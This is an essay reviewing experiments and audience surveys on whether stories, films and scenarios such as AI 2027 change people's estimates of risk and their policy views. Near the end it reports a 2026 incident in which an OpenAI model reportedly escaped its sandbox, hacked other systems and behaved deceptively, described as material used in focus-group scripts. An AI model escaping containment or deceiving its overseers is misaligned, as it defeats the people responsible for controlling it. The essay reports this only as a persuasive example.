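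His forecasts have since moved in both directions. One milestone he tracks is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. The project's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

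Forecasters should revise their estimates, but readers who remember a story with a date may mistake a revision for a retraction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several news articles about the changes, including one in *The Guardian*, contained substantial errors. The story's title probably contributed to the confusion because it gives a single year.

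Tversky and Kahneman's research suggests a more basic objection, that every date, theft and government decision in *AI 2027* makes the full sequence less likely while making the forecast feel more convincing to many readers. The usual defence is that detail helps people disagree. A favourable blog post, *AI 2027: Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander*, argues that readers can see exactly where they disagree with the forecasters and think about what follows from that disagreement. A bare prediction of superhuman AI by 2027 gives them much less to examine.

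To encourage disagreement, the *AI 2027* project offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the forecasters' minds on an important point, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. If Koehler is right about why imagining an outcome raises confidence in it, the alternative scenarios should do the most to counter that effect, because they give readers another future to imagine. The two endings of *AI 2027* do this only partly, because they share a beginning. A reader who considers both has still imagined only one way of reaching superhuman AI.

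### Imagined futures and support for policy

A scenario may also change what people want done about a danger, whether or not they come to think it more likely. *Narrative influence on support of a public policy* (de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov, 2024) tested this in the Netherlands. In the experiment, 150 people read one of two fictional stories of about 300 words, set in a bleak future where the country suffers from either climate change or its dependence on imported energy. They then decided how much of a small sum of real money to contribute in a game that represented paying taxes for a new nuclear plant. They gave 77 percent on average, compared with 65 and 67 percent in two control groups who read no story.

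The stories contained arguments for nuclear power that people in the first control group had found persuasive, so a plain list of the same arguments might have worked as well. The three groups also took part at different times, and the Dutch government approved new nuclear plants before the last group took part. That probably didn't distort the result, because the two control groups contributed almost the same amount. Readers of one story who found its main character manipulative tended to contribute less, which is a reason for caution about having a character voice a campaigner's arguments.

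In the As-If Machine experiments, writing a personal story made science funding and satellite security feel closer than a ready-made story did, by about the same amount for each issue. But its advantage in changing policy attitudes was 0.54 SD for satellite security and only 0.16 SD for science funding, so making a danger feel closer doesn't guarantee much more support for acting on it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The advantage in attitudes was 0.32 SD among people who knew little about science funding and close to zero among the rest. If familiarity is the reason, AI scenarios will change fewer policy views as AI risk becomes an ordinary political topic.

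The ready-made stories are more relevant to books, and they had little effect. Compared with writing about an unrelated subject, writing a personal story changed policy attitudes by 0.10 SD for science funding, which could be due to chance, and by 0.67 SD for satellites. Subtracting the personal story's advantage over the ready-made stories puts the ready-made stories about 0.06 SD behind unrelated writing for science funding and 0.13 SD ahead for satellites.

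Participants' comments also show that the same detail can both help and hurt a scenario. In the science funding scenario, budget cuts had led to a 14-month wait for a specialist. The wait was the second most common theme both in what participants said worked and in what they said didn't. It helped some of them picture the consequences, while others thought no one with a serious illness would wait that long. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive criticisms were about implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet the satellite stories changed attitudes more, so a scenario can evidently put some people off and still succeed on average.

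Neither the nuclear power study nor the As-If Machine experiments measured how likely people thought the bleak future was. Research on COVID-19 comes closer to measuring this, and to the mix of fact and fiction in a book like Yudkowsky and Soares's. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues in which pairing facts with an imagined scenario improved people's perception of the risk. The researchers could call this an improvement because they could estimate the real infection risk from data, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

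## Surveys of cinema and television audiences

In most of these experiments, people read a short text because a researcher had asked them to. Cinema audiences choose a film, pay for it and watch it for two hours, so surveys of them better reflect how people ordinarily encounter stories, but these surveys usually lack a control group. Researchers have studied *The Day After Tomorrow* most closely, and the film seems to have left many viewers more worried about climate change but less sure that it would happen.

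### *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich

In the film, global warming shuts down a North Atlantic current and brings on a new ice age almost at once. Scientists in 2004 could not rule out the shutdown, but the sudden freeze had no scientific basis.

For *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) approached people who had bought tickets in the foyer of a cinema in Norwich, England, and offered a discount voucher to anyone who would fill in two nearly identical questionnaires, one before the film and one straight after it. Of the 404 people who started, 301 completed both.

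After the film, viewers' average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or a little over 0.2 SD. About 26 percent gave a higher answer, 12 percent gave a lower one and the rest did not change. Their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale, or 0.13 SD. This fall is small, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.4 points, but concern moved in the opposite direction. If Lowe and colleagues had asked only about concern, they would have missed the fall and the film would have looked modestly successful.

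Lowe and colleagues describe the fall as a weaker belief in extreme events, which is not quite what they measured. They asked about sudden climate change like that in the film only after viewers had seen it. Viewers then rated its likelihood at 4.34 on average, near the middle of a scale from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain". Many of them had probably never considered a sudden ice age before, so the film may have made its own scenario seem more likely, even though it made climate change in general seem less likely.

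Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species. Their concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified organisms did not reliably change, so they were not simply rating every risk higher the second time. But the film had given them no new information about radioactive waste, which suggests that the extra concern came partly from a general mood of worry about the environment. A story about an AI takeover might likewise make readers more worried about AI in general without persuading them of any claim about takeovers.

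A month later, 11 of the viewers joined small discussion groups. Most did not believe the film's events, and one asked, "how can you freeze the world in a day?" Another complained of not knowing "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have made a stronger impression if viewers had known how scientific it was. A third participant would have taken the film more seriously if it had come from the BBC.

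Eleven volunteers can't represent an audience, but the complaint about truth and Hollywood applies to much embedded fiction. These viewers knew the film was fictional but wanted to know which parts of it to believe. A general fiction label doesn't specify this, and neither did the general warning given to the history students.

### The same film in Germany

Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, questioned 1,118 people in six German cities before and after the film. They expected the drama to strengthen belief in climate change, but the share who called it "very probable" fell from 41.8 to 25.7 percent. Most of those who changed their minds moved only one step, to "rather probable". The share who considered climate change improbable rose from 9 to 11 percent.

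This result is harder to dismiss than most findings from before-and-after surveys. The interviewers introduced themselves as working for the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, so anyone who wanted to please them would have given a higher probability after the film rather than a lower one. Viewers also did not become less willing to give strong answers in general. The share who called climate change "extremely dangerous" for humanity was 56 percent both before and after the film, and more people saw it as a danger to Germany afterward.

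Reusswig and colleagues reject the explanation that viewers dismissed the film as fantasy and became more sceptical about climate change as a result. Only about 10 percent said the film had nothing to do with reality, while 79 percent called it exaggerated but scientifically grounded. A rough check of their figures supports this conclusion. Before the film, 461 people called climate change "very probable", and 247 of them gave a lower answer afterwards. Of the 107 people who dismissed the film as fiction, 18 still called climate change "very probable", so at most 89 of the 247 can have come from that group. Dismissal can therefore explain at most about a third of the lowered answers, and probably far fewer.

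Reusswig and colleagues suggest that the film clashed with what viewers had learned from the news. They expected slow warming, mostly in distant countries, and the film showed them a sudden freeze in New York. Since few of them could judge whether that was scientifically plausible, they may have become less sure about climate change as a whole. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but it fits the answers to another question. The share of viewers who named cold waves among the most dangerous consequences of climate change rose from 11 to 31 percent, evidently because they had added the film's ice age to their idea of climate change.

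In that case, some of them may have given lower odds the second time because "climate change" now meant something more dramatic to them, not because they had changed their minds about warming. The same could happen with AI. Someone who starts a book with a vague idea of "AI catastrophe" and finishes it thinking of Sable may give a lower probability the second time, because one particular route to disaster is less likely than disaster by any route. Researchers could guard against this by defining "catastrophe" in both questionnaires.

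The German figures also show how easily a film can appear to convert sceptics in such a survey. Of the 99 people who thought climate change improbable before the film, 51, or about half, called it probable afterwards. But 78 people moved the other way. They made up only 8 percent of those who had initially thought climate change probable, because that group was much larger.

Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the film affected nobody, and only a control group could have shown how many of the 51 to expect from this effect alone. Regression can't explain the fall across the whole audience, though, because it pulls high and low answers towards the middle without moving the average.

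### Viewers and non-viewers in the United States

Americans seem to have reacted differently. Leiserowitz ran national surveys one week before the release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, three weeks after it and four months after it. He published the study as *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) and described the surveys in a later essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*. He found that 83 percent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. Viewers were also more convinced that climate change was real, and more of them expected it to bring more intense weather.

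Leiserowitz concludes that films can have a social impact "at scale". The comparison with non-viewers is an advantage over the European surveys, but people who already worried about the climate were probably more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, which helps but can't remove the problem, because two people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate.

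Surveying the whole country before and after the release avoids comparing viewers with non-viewers, but it could hardly have detected the film's effect. About 10 percent of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap in concern, national concern would have risen by only about 1 point. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Leiserowitz's best evidence of an effect is that viewers were more likely to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start a new ice age. Viewers may well have been more worried about the climate before they saw the film, but it is less obvious why they would already have held these two beliefs, on which its plot depends. The result also agrees with the new German interest in waves of cold, so audiences in both countries apparently picked up the film's premise.

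Belief in climate change fell in Germany but was higher among American viewers. The German audience's starting point may explain part of the difference. Before the film, 91 percent already considered climate change probable, so few people could be persuaded and many could become less certain. Alternatively, the American viewers may have been more convinced before they saw the film. Leiserowitz's comparison can't rule that out, whereas the German researchers questioned the same people before and after the film.

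### *The Age of Stupid*

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is much closer to the mixture of fact and fiction in books about AI risk. Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man living alone in the ruined world of 2055, who looks through footage from 2008 and asks why people did not save themselves when they had the chance. The footage is real and includes a French mountain guide whose glaciers are shrinking, an English wind farm developer whose neighbours oppose his plans, and an Indian businessman who is starting a budget airline. *The Social Dilemma* also combines documentary material with acted scenes, but in *The Age of Stupid* the fiction frames the facts.

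Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, surveyed 241 people before and after screenings in Edinburgh during the film's opening days. Afterward, she asked them how likely it was that climate change and related problems would devastate the world by 2055 in the way they had just seen. About 71 percent put the chance at 66 percent or higher, and fewer than 8 percent put it below one in three. Howell points out that climate scientists did not expect anything so severe by then. The audience, which was highly educated, therefore considered the scenario much more likely than the science supported.

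Howell asked this question only once, so the answers don't show whether the film caused the viewers' pessimism. Most of it probably existed already. In the first questionnaire, before the film, 82 percent said they were "very concerned" about climate change, 62 percent had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned about it, and 36 percent were actively involved in such a group. Another question, asked both before and after the film, offers a rough baseline. Beforehand, 85 percent agreed that they feared humanity would not do enough to prevent catastrophic climate change, and 88 percent agreed afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

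The film did change some other answers. The share who felt motivated to do something rose from 90 to 96 percent, and the share who believed they could help stop climate change getting worse rose from 86 to 94 percent. But 15 percent felt more confused about what they could do, and 11 percent were less convinced that there was any point in reducing their own emissions.

Howell measured concern in two ways. On the ordinary scale, the share who were "very concerned" rose only from 82 to 83 percent. But when she asked people directly whether their concern had increased, 83 percent said yes, and more than half said "a lot". People who had already chosen the highest rating could not show an increase on the scale, so many of them may have been telling the truth. They may also have liked the film and wanted to give it credit. When readers say that a book about AI alarmed them, their answers are hard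 to interpret for the same reasons, especially if they were already alarmed when they bought it.

### Why the two films may have differed

The surveys can't show that a purely fictional disaster makes people doubt the danger while one set among real interviews convinces them, although the results for the two films seem to suggest it. Nobody knows whether *The Age of Stupid* changed anyone's estimate of the odds. The researchers asked about each film's own scenario only after people had watched it, so the only comparison available is between a middling rating for the sudden ice age and a high one for the ruined world of 2055.

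The films attracted different audiences, which could account for the whole difference. In Norwich, most viewers had come because they liked the trailer, and 5 percent because they were interested in climate or environmental films. In Edinburgh, 78 percent gave interest in or concern about climate change as a reason for coming. Howell calls the effect of the film she studied "preaching to the converted". The effect of genre therefore can't be separated from the effect of audience.

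The German survey could partly separate the effect of the film from that of its audience, because 36 percent of the viewers came because they were interested in the climate and 35 percent because they liked disaster films. If belief fell equally in both groups, the kind of audience would be a poor explanation for the fall. The survey would still not show how disaster fans would have reacted to *The Age of Stupid*.

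An oddity in the wording of one question can't explain the fall in belief, because belief fell in both Norwich and Germany, where the questions differed. The Norwich question was about people's own lifetimes and the German one about climate change at any time. Wording may still explain part of the contrast with Edinburgh, because Howell asked about devastation from climate change "and related problems" and allowed nearly half a century for it to happen.

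The scenarios also differ in how realistic they are. Floods and refugees after decades of warming fit what most people had heard about climate change, while an almost instant ice age contradicts it. Theories about perceived realism predict that viewers will resist the ice age more, and several people in the Norwich groups objected in particular to how fast the climate changes in the film. I slightly prefer this explanation to the others, but only because more than one kind of evidence fits it.

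The documentary strands may also have helped, by giving viewers the reasons for belief that the *X-Files* episode lacked. Nobody has compared an audience shown the whole film with one shown the interviews without Postlethwaite. *The Age of Stupid* therefore shows that a committed audience will accept a fictional frame around real footage, but whether the frame adds anything is still unknown.

### How long the effects last

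Howell sent her viewers another questionnaire 10 to 14 weeks after the film, and 162 answered. *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals’ attitudes* (Howell, 2014) reports a last round after 15 months, with 104 people. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some of the German viewers after about four weeks and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers. Of those 101, 99 had answered the question about probability each time.

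| Film and answer | People | Before | Straight after | Later | Time of last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, Germany: climate change is "very probable" | 99 | 48% | 30% | 33% | About 4 weeks |
| *The Age of Stupid*: motivated to do something | 241, later 162 | 90% | 96% | 91% | 10 to 14 weeks |
| *The Age of Stupid*: able to help stop it getting worse | 241, later 162 | 86% | 94% | 88% | 10 to 14 weeks |
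| *The Age of Stupid*: motivated to do something | 104 | 94% | 95% | 90% | 15 months |
| *The Age of Stupid*: able to help stop it getting worse | 104 | 89% | 94% | 87% | 15 months |

The increases in motivation and in the sense of being able to help had disappeared by the first follow-up. People in the Norwich discussion groups described a similar decline after only a month, when daily life had crowded out their good intentions. In the German sample, however, most of the fall in judged probability remained after four weeks.

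These findings do not establish that doubts outlast enthusiasm, a pattern that would work against writers of alarming scenarios. The German follow-up came much sooner, concerned a different film and relied on about 100 volunteers. It showed no sign of a sleeper effect.

Plans inspired by *The Age of Stupid* did not last well either. Twenty respondents to the final questionnaire had earlier said that the film had made them plan to take their holidays that year without flying. Nine of them flew anyway, and Howell calculated that about ten would have flown if their plans had made no difference. People who had decided not to fly for other reasons were more likely to keep to their decision.

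After 15 months, many people credited the film with habits, such as washing clothes at a lower temperature, that they had earlier said were unrelated to it. Howell suspects that people who sympathised with the film's aims gave it more credit as their memories faded. An author who collects testimonials from readers a year after publication may therefore hear about effects the book never had.

Long follow-ups also leave time for other events to affect viewers' answers. The share of Howell's viewers who thought it worthwhile to lobby politicians about climate change rose slightly after the film, from 89 to 91 percent, and then fell to 83 percent by the first follow-up. The film is unlikely to have caused that fall, since British newspapers had revealed between the two surveys that members of parliament were abusing their expenses. A control group exposed to the same news would have helped separate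 its effect from the film's.

She considered such a group impractical, because she would have had to find equally committed people who would promise not to see the film for 15 months. Because there was no such group, the results could understate the film's lasting effects. If concern about the climate was falling everywhere, viewers whose concern returned to its starting level would have avoided the decline seen in everyone else.

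### *Don't Look Up*

In Adam McKay's satire *Don't Look Up*, which Netflix released in December 2021, scientists fail to make politicians and journalists take an approaching comet seriously, and it destroys human civilisation at the end. The comet stands for climate change. Because the danger in the film is invented, viewers have to apply the lesson to climate change themselves, and the film contains hardly any climate science for them to object to.

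In *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022 to compare people who had seen the film with people who had not. They also compared viewers by how absorbed they were in the film. More absorbed viewers held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, among both Republicans and Democrats.

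Merry and Payne take this as a sign that absorption in entertainment can shape public opinion. It may, but they surveyed people only once, months after the film came out, so existing opinions may have affected how absorbed people were. People who already care about climate change are likely to enjoy a satire about people who ignore it, and others may find it smug and stop paying attention. Green and Brock's early experiments on absorption had the same weakness, even though the researchers chose what their students read.

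In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, Marshall and Lu (2022) report, based on a national survey with more than 2,700 responses, that the film made Democrats 1 percent and independents 9 percent more supportive of immediate government action on the climate, but made Republicans 15 percent less supportive. Marshall and Lu work for Potential Energy, a group that tests messages about climate change.

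These findings are compatible. The most absorbed Republican viewers could have been more supportive of climate action than other Republican viewers, while Republican viewers as a whole were less supportive than Republicans who skipped the film. Merry and Payne's result on absorption describes differences among viewers, so it can't show whether viewers as a whole became more or less supportive.

If Marshall and Lu compared viewers with non-viewers of the same party, the Republican result is more surprising than the others. People who choose a film about climate change probably care more about the subject than the rest of their party does, so viewers would look more supportive even if the film had no effect. This could explain the result for independents but not for Republicans, whose difference goes the other way, though some Republicans may have watched because they expected to dislike the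 film.

Dividing the sample by party and by viewing also leaves small groups to compare. If it included 200 Republicans who had seen the film and 700 who had not, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 8 points. A gap of 15 points would probably not be due to chance, but its size would be very uncertain. The result gives authors writing about AI a reason to check sceptics separately, but it does not prove that satire drives sceptics away.

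### Finding a fair comparison

Some films are so popular that few suitable non-viewers are left for comparison. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. It resembles stories about AI takeover more closely than the climate films do, because it showed a catastrophe that nobody had lived through, caused by a technology that already existed. But Americans who missed it were an unusual group, and many would have read about it or heard colleagues discuss it the next day. Comparing them with viewers could make the film's effect look too small, because the publicity had reached both groups, or too large, if the non-viewers already cared less about nuclear war.

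Cinemas offer an inexpensive way to avoid many of the problems with questioning viewers twice. Researchers could randomly assign each ticket holder to be questioned either before or after the film, much as Nera and colleagues did in their first *X-Files* experiment. The people questioned beforehand would serve as a control group who had chosen the same film on the same evening. Nobody would answer the same question twice, so viewers could not try to be consistent with their earlier answers or guess which ones the researchers hoped to see change.

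The researchers would have to make sure that people who disliked the film did not leave without answering. The results would cover only ticket buyers, and only their views in the first few minutes after the credits. But for a film about AI, the researchers could ask both halves how likely a clearly defined catastrophe is, how worried they are and how far they trust the experts on screen. None of these surveys measured all three in a way that separates the film's effect from differences in who chose to watch it.

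## Tests of stories and messages about AI risk

None of the films in those surveys was about AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to versions of a nonfiction work about AI risk with or without its story, or a controlled study of people who read *AI 2027* or watched a film about AI risk. 80,000 Hours filmed *AI 2027* before it filmed the Sable story, and Messinger and Floyd (2026) report in *New Video* that the earlier film has passed 10 million views, though views don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

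Researchers have instead compared different messages about AI, most of which contain no story. Their results show how far people's views move after a few minutes of plain reading, which is the effect an author hopes to exceed by adding a story.

### A vivid forecast and 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to the missing test. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Each participant received one of four readings at random.

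One reading came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts rapid progress towards superintelligence. Field chose it for its vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. Another was Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern, and a third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The baseline was a *WIRED* news article about preventing the misuse of AI, which does not mention extinction.

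Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but chance could explain the rise, and the scenario did not reliably change opinions more than the *WIRED* article did. Participants also rated how plausible and convincing they found the text. Russell's text scored highest, but the differences were not statistically significant.

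Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text. The margin of error on a comparison between two texts is therefore about 0.6 SD, more than twice the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size. It was also too small to study sceptics separately. Before reading, 43 percent of participants agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, which would leave nine or ten sceptics per text.

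The four readings also differ in author, subject and argument, and Aschenbrenner's is a forecast based on trends, not a story with characters. Several of the objections Field quotes are about those trends. One participant complained that people who extrapolate from a graph this way would expect transistors to shrink without limit. Another saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field does not say which text that participant had read, but scenario writers should take the comment seriously because this reader took drama as a sign that evidence was missing.

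A much smaller experiment did randomly assign people to read an invented scenario. Its author recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made a breakthrough in AI. Everyone then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The title, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, states the author's cautious conclusion.

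With about 21 people in each group, that result could easily be due to chance. Still, it raises the possibility that people who imagine a crisis also imagine someone averting it, which the theories about absorption overlook. A reader could finish a story about an AI takeover more convinced both that AI is dangerous and that governments will step in, which could leave their estimate of the odds of extinction unchanged.

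### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (Ward et al., 2024) compared two versions of short stories about AI risks, one about a single victim and the other using statistics to describe the scale of the problem. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about one of several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, which the researchers edited for consistency.

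People were more concerned about AI risks after reading any of the stories, and slightly more so after reading about a single victim. Judging by the sample size and the result of the statistical test, the single-victim versions raised concern by at most about 0.1 SD more than the others, half of what researchers commonly call a small effect.

Participants also found the single-victim versions more vivid. In the researchers' analysis, vividness accounted for about two thirds of the difference in concern, and the remainder could be due to chance. How controllable the risk seemed made almost no difference. But Ward and colleagues measured vividness without varying it separately, so something that often accompanies it, such as sympathy for the victim, may have caused the extra concern.

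The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. So an invented case can evidently alarm people at least as much as real ones, which fits the experiments on fiction labels. But a nerve agent is deadlier than a deepfake, and a real nerve agent attack might have alarmed readers even more.

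The study compared two kinds of story, so it can't show what fiction adds to a factual argument. Because every participant read about some harm from AI, it also can't rule out that part of the general rise in concern came from answering the same questions twice. The reported measures do not include credibility. Readers could have worried more about nerve agents while thinking less of whoever wrote the story.

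Ward and colleagues note that their advice is hard to apply to extinction, because no one has yet been a victim of it and the potential victims number in the billions. Fiction is one of the few ways around this, since a novelist can invent one person for readers to care about. Ward and colleagues also warn that a portrayal can be too vivid, and suggest that the television drama *Chernobyl* may have been so for nuclear power.

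### Headlines and articles without a plot

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) uses "narrative" to mean a general account of the danger from AI, rather than a story. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of introductory text. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

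Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction from AI distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, different groups read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers found no consistent evidence of such distraction.

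The headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the standard deviation was a little over 1 point, which is common on such scales, the rise was about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is close to the average effect of a story compared with no message, even though these headlines had no plot. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

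The result is hard to interpret because the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. People could give a higher rating because they thought AI could cause a catastrophe, even if they doubted that it would. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might mix separate judgements and added separate scales for likelihood and impact. In every group, people still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

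Whole articles can have a larger effect. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI. Some then read an invented news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, and others read one on its benefits. Everyone rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. On a seven-point scale, readers of the risk article gave ratings 0.8 points lower than people who read only the definition. The article on benefits raised ratings by half as much.

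The risk article increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, so an article can greatly change what people expect from AI without changing what they want done about it as much. It also reduced trust in science to solve problems in general. An author who wants readers to trust scientists' warnings about AI might see that as a drawback.

The article covered dangers such as machine errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the study can't show whether people find an AI takeover plausible. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the control group had no article to read. The remaining article readers may have been more patient or more interested than the control group, which could have distorted the comparison.

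In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that it "thinks", changes people's opinions of it. They found that any immediate effect was small. Mainly to check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI, and analysed the answers of 97 people.

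These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. The data on social impact were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not, and the data on safety testing were 37 times as likely. Hou and colleagues also asked whether humans might lose control of AI, but the result was inconclusive.

Loss of control is the outcome closest to an AI takeover, so this result is a useful warning that a darker view of AI does not necessarily mean belief in a takeover. But it is not strong evidence that the articles had no effect on that belief, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, always in the same order. If people were less inclined to agree with the later questions, the change in wording could have hidden a real increase. The same problem weakens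 the result on safety testing, but not the one on social impact, for which the question stayed the same.

### Should authors talk about nearer dangers?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms that people can connect to their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

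Trippenbach and colleagues give several psychological reasons why people may dismiss warnings about AI risk. People avoid reminders of their own death, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then provoke them to dismiss it. People also underestimate exponential growth, which the researchers say is why *AI 2027* "feels" unrealistic to the public. And people know AI takeovers only from films, which may make the whole subject look like a superhero plot.

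They support these claims with general research on how people react to death, growth and unfamiliar dangers. They did not test *AI 2027* on readers. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

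This method ranks messages well, but it can't show how persuasive any of them is. Some theme has to come last, even if all six are persuasive. A message about extinction could raise someone's estimate of the danger and still lose every comparison with a message about their children. Also, the aim was to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, which is different from making a claim believable.

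One message resembled a story. In a single sentence, someone described an AI that had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The message performed so badly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete risks work better than emotional but "detached storytelling". But a reader can't become absorbed in one sentence, so the result has little bearing on three chapters or a film.

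*The Day After*, the 1983 drama about nuclear war, is an awkward exception to their argument, since they count it among the films that succeeded in mobilising the public. They attribute its success to the fact that many viewers could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War and knew the pictures from Hiroshima. This is plausible, and it would mean that mobilising the public with a film about an AI takeover is harder. But without a comparable film that failed, it remains one explanation among several.

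Making a danger seem closer in time may not make people more worried about it. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment from March 2024 that told people experts expected machines to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Some participants read that this would happen in 2026, others in 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. People who read an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a late one. The year in the title of *AI 2027* may therefore alarm readers less than its writers or critics suppose, although a date in a short text is easier to ignore than one that organises a whole story.

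### A real escape

A message can also be concrete because it describes a real event. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with different scripts.

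In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details of a real incident became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and had hacked others and behaved deceptively. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

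Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of this incident and reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Warnings about the future that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

That makes sense, because a true report of an escape is evidence that an AI can escape. But Engagious compared a true account with the opinions of executives, so its results don't show how an invented account would have performed.

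The evidence is also informal. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, and replaced it with a more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues fear that associations with Hollywood make the danger easier to dismiss. Participants in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned science fiction, but the script still persuaded them better than the first one had. Associations with films evidently don't have to ruin a message. The script's admission may even have helped, by raising the objection before the participants could.

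Participants in the first round of groups supported all six proposed measures, including government tests of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. A campaigner who only wants those measures may not need a story or even an argument about extinction.

### Plain arguments and stated probabilities

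Few of these studies asked people to estimate the probability of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports informal polls that did. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again.

In the main poll, with 500 Americans, 20 percent of estimates went up, 15 percent went down and the rest stayed the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. The format of the question probably mattered more than the arguments, since people gave much lower estimates when they chose from ranges than when they answered in other formats.

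One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the least effective at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. Ratings of how convincing a message is may therefore be a poor measure of whether people followed it. That would be a problem for researchers who plan to measure a book's credibility by asking readers to score it.

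The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. The conservatives Engagious studied were similarly unmoved by warnings from company heads, but the expert argument may have done poorly for a simpler reason. It mentioned a 5 percent chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe, and a reader commenting on the results suggested that this figure pulled estimates down. Participants' average estimate was 24 percent before they read anything.

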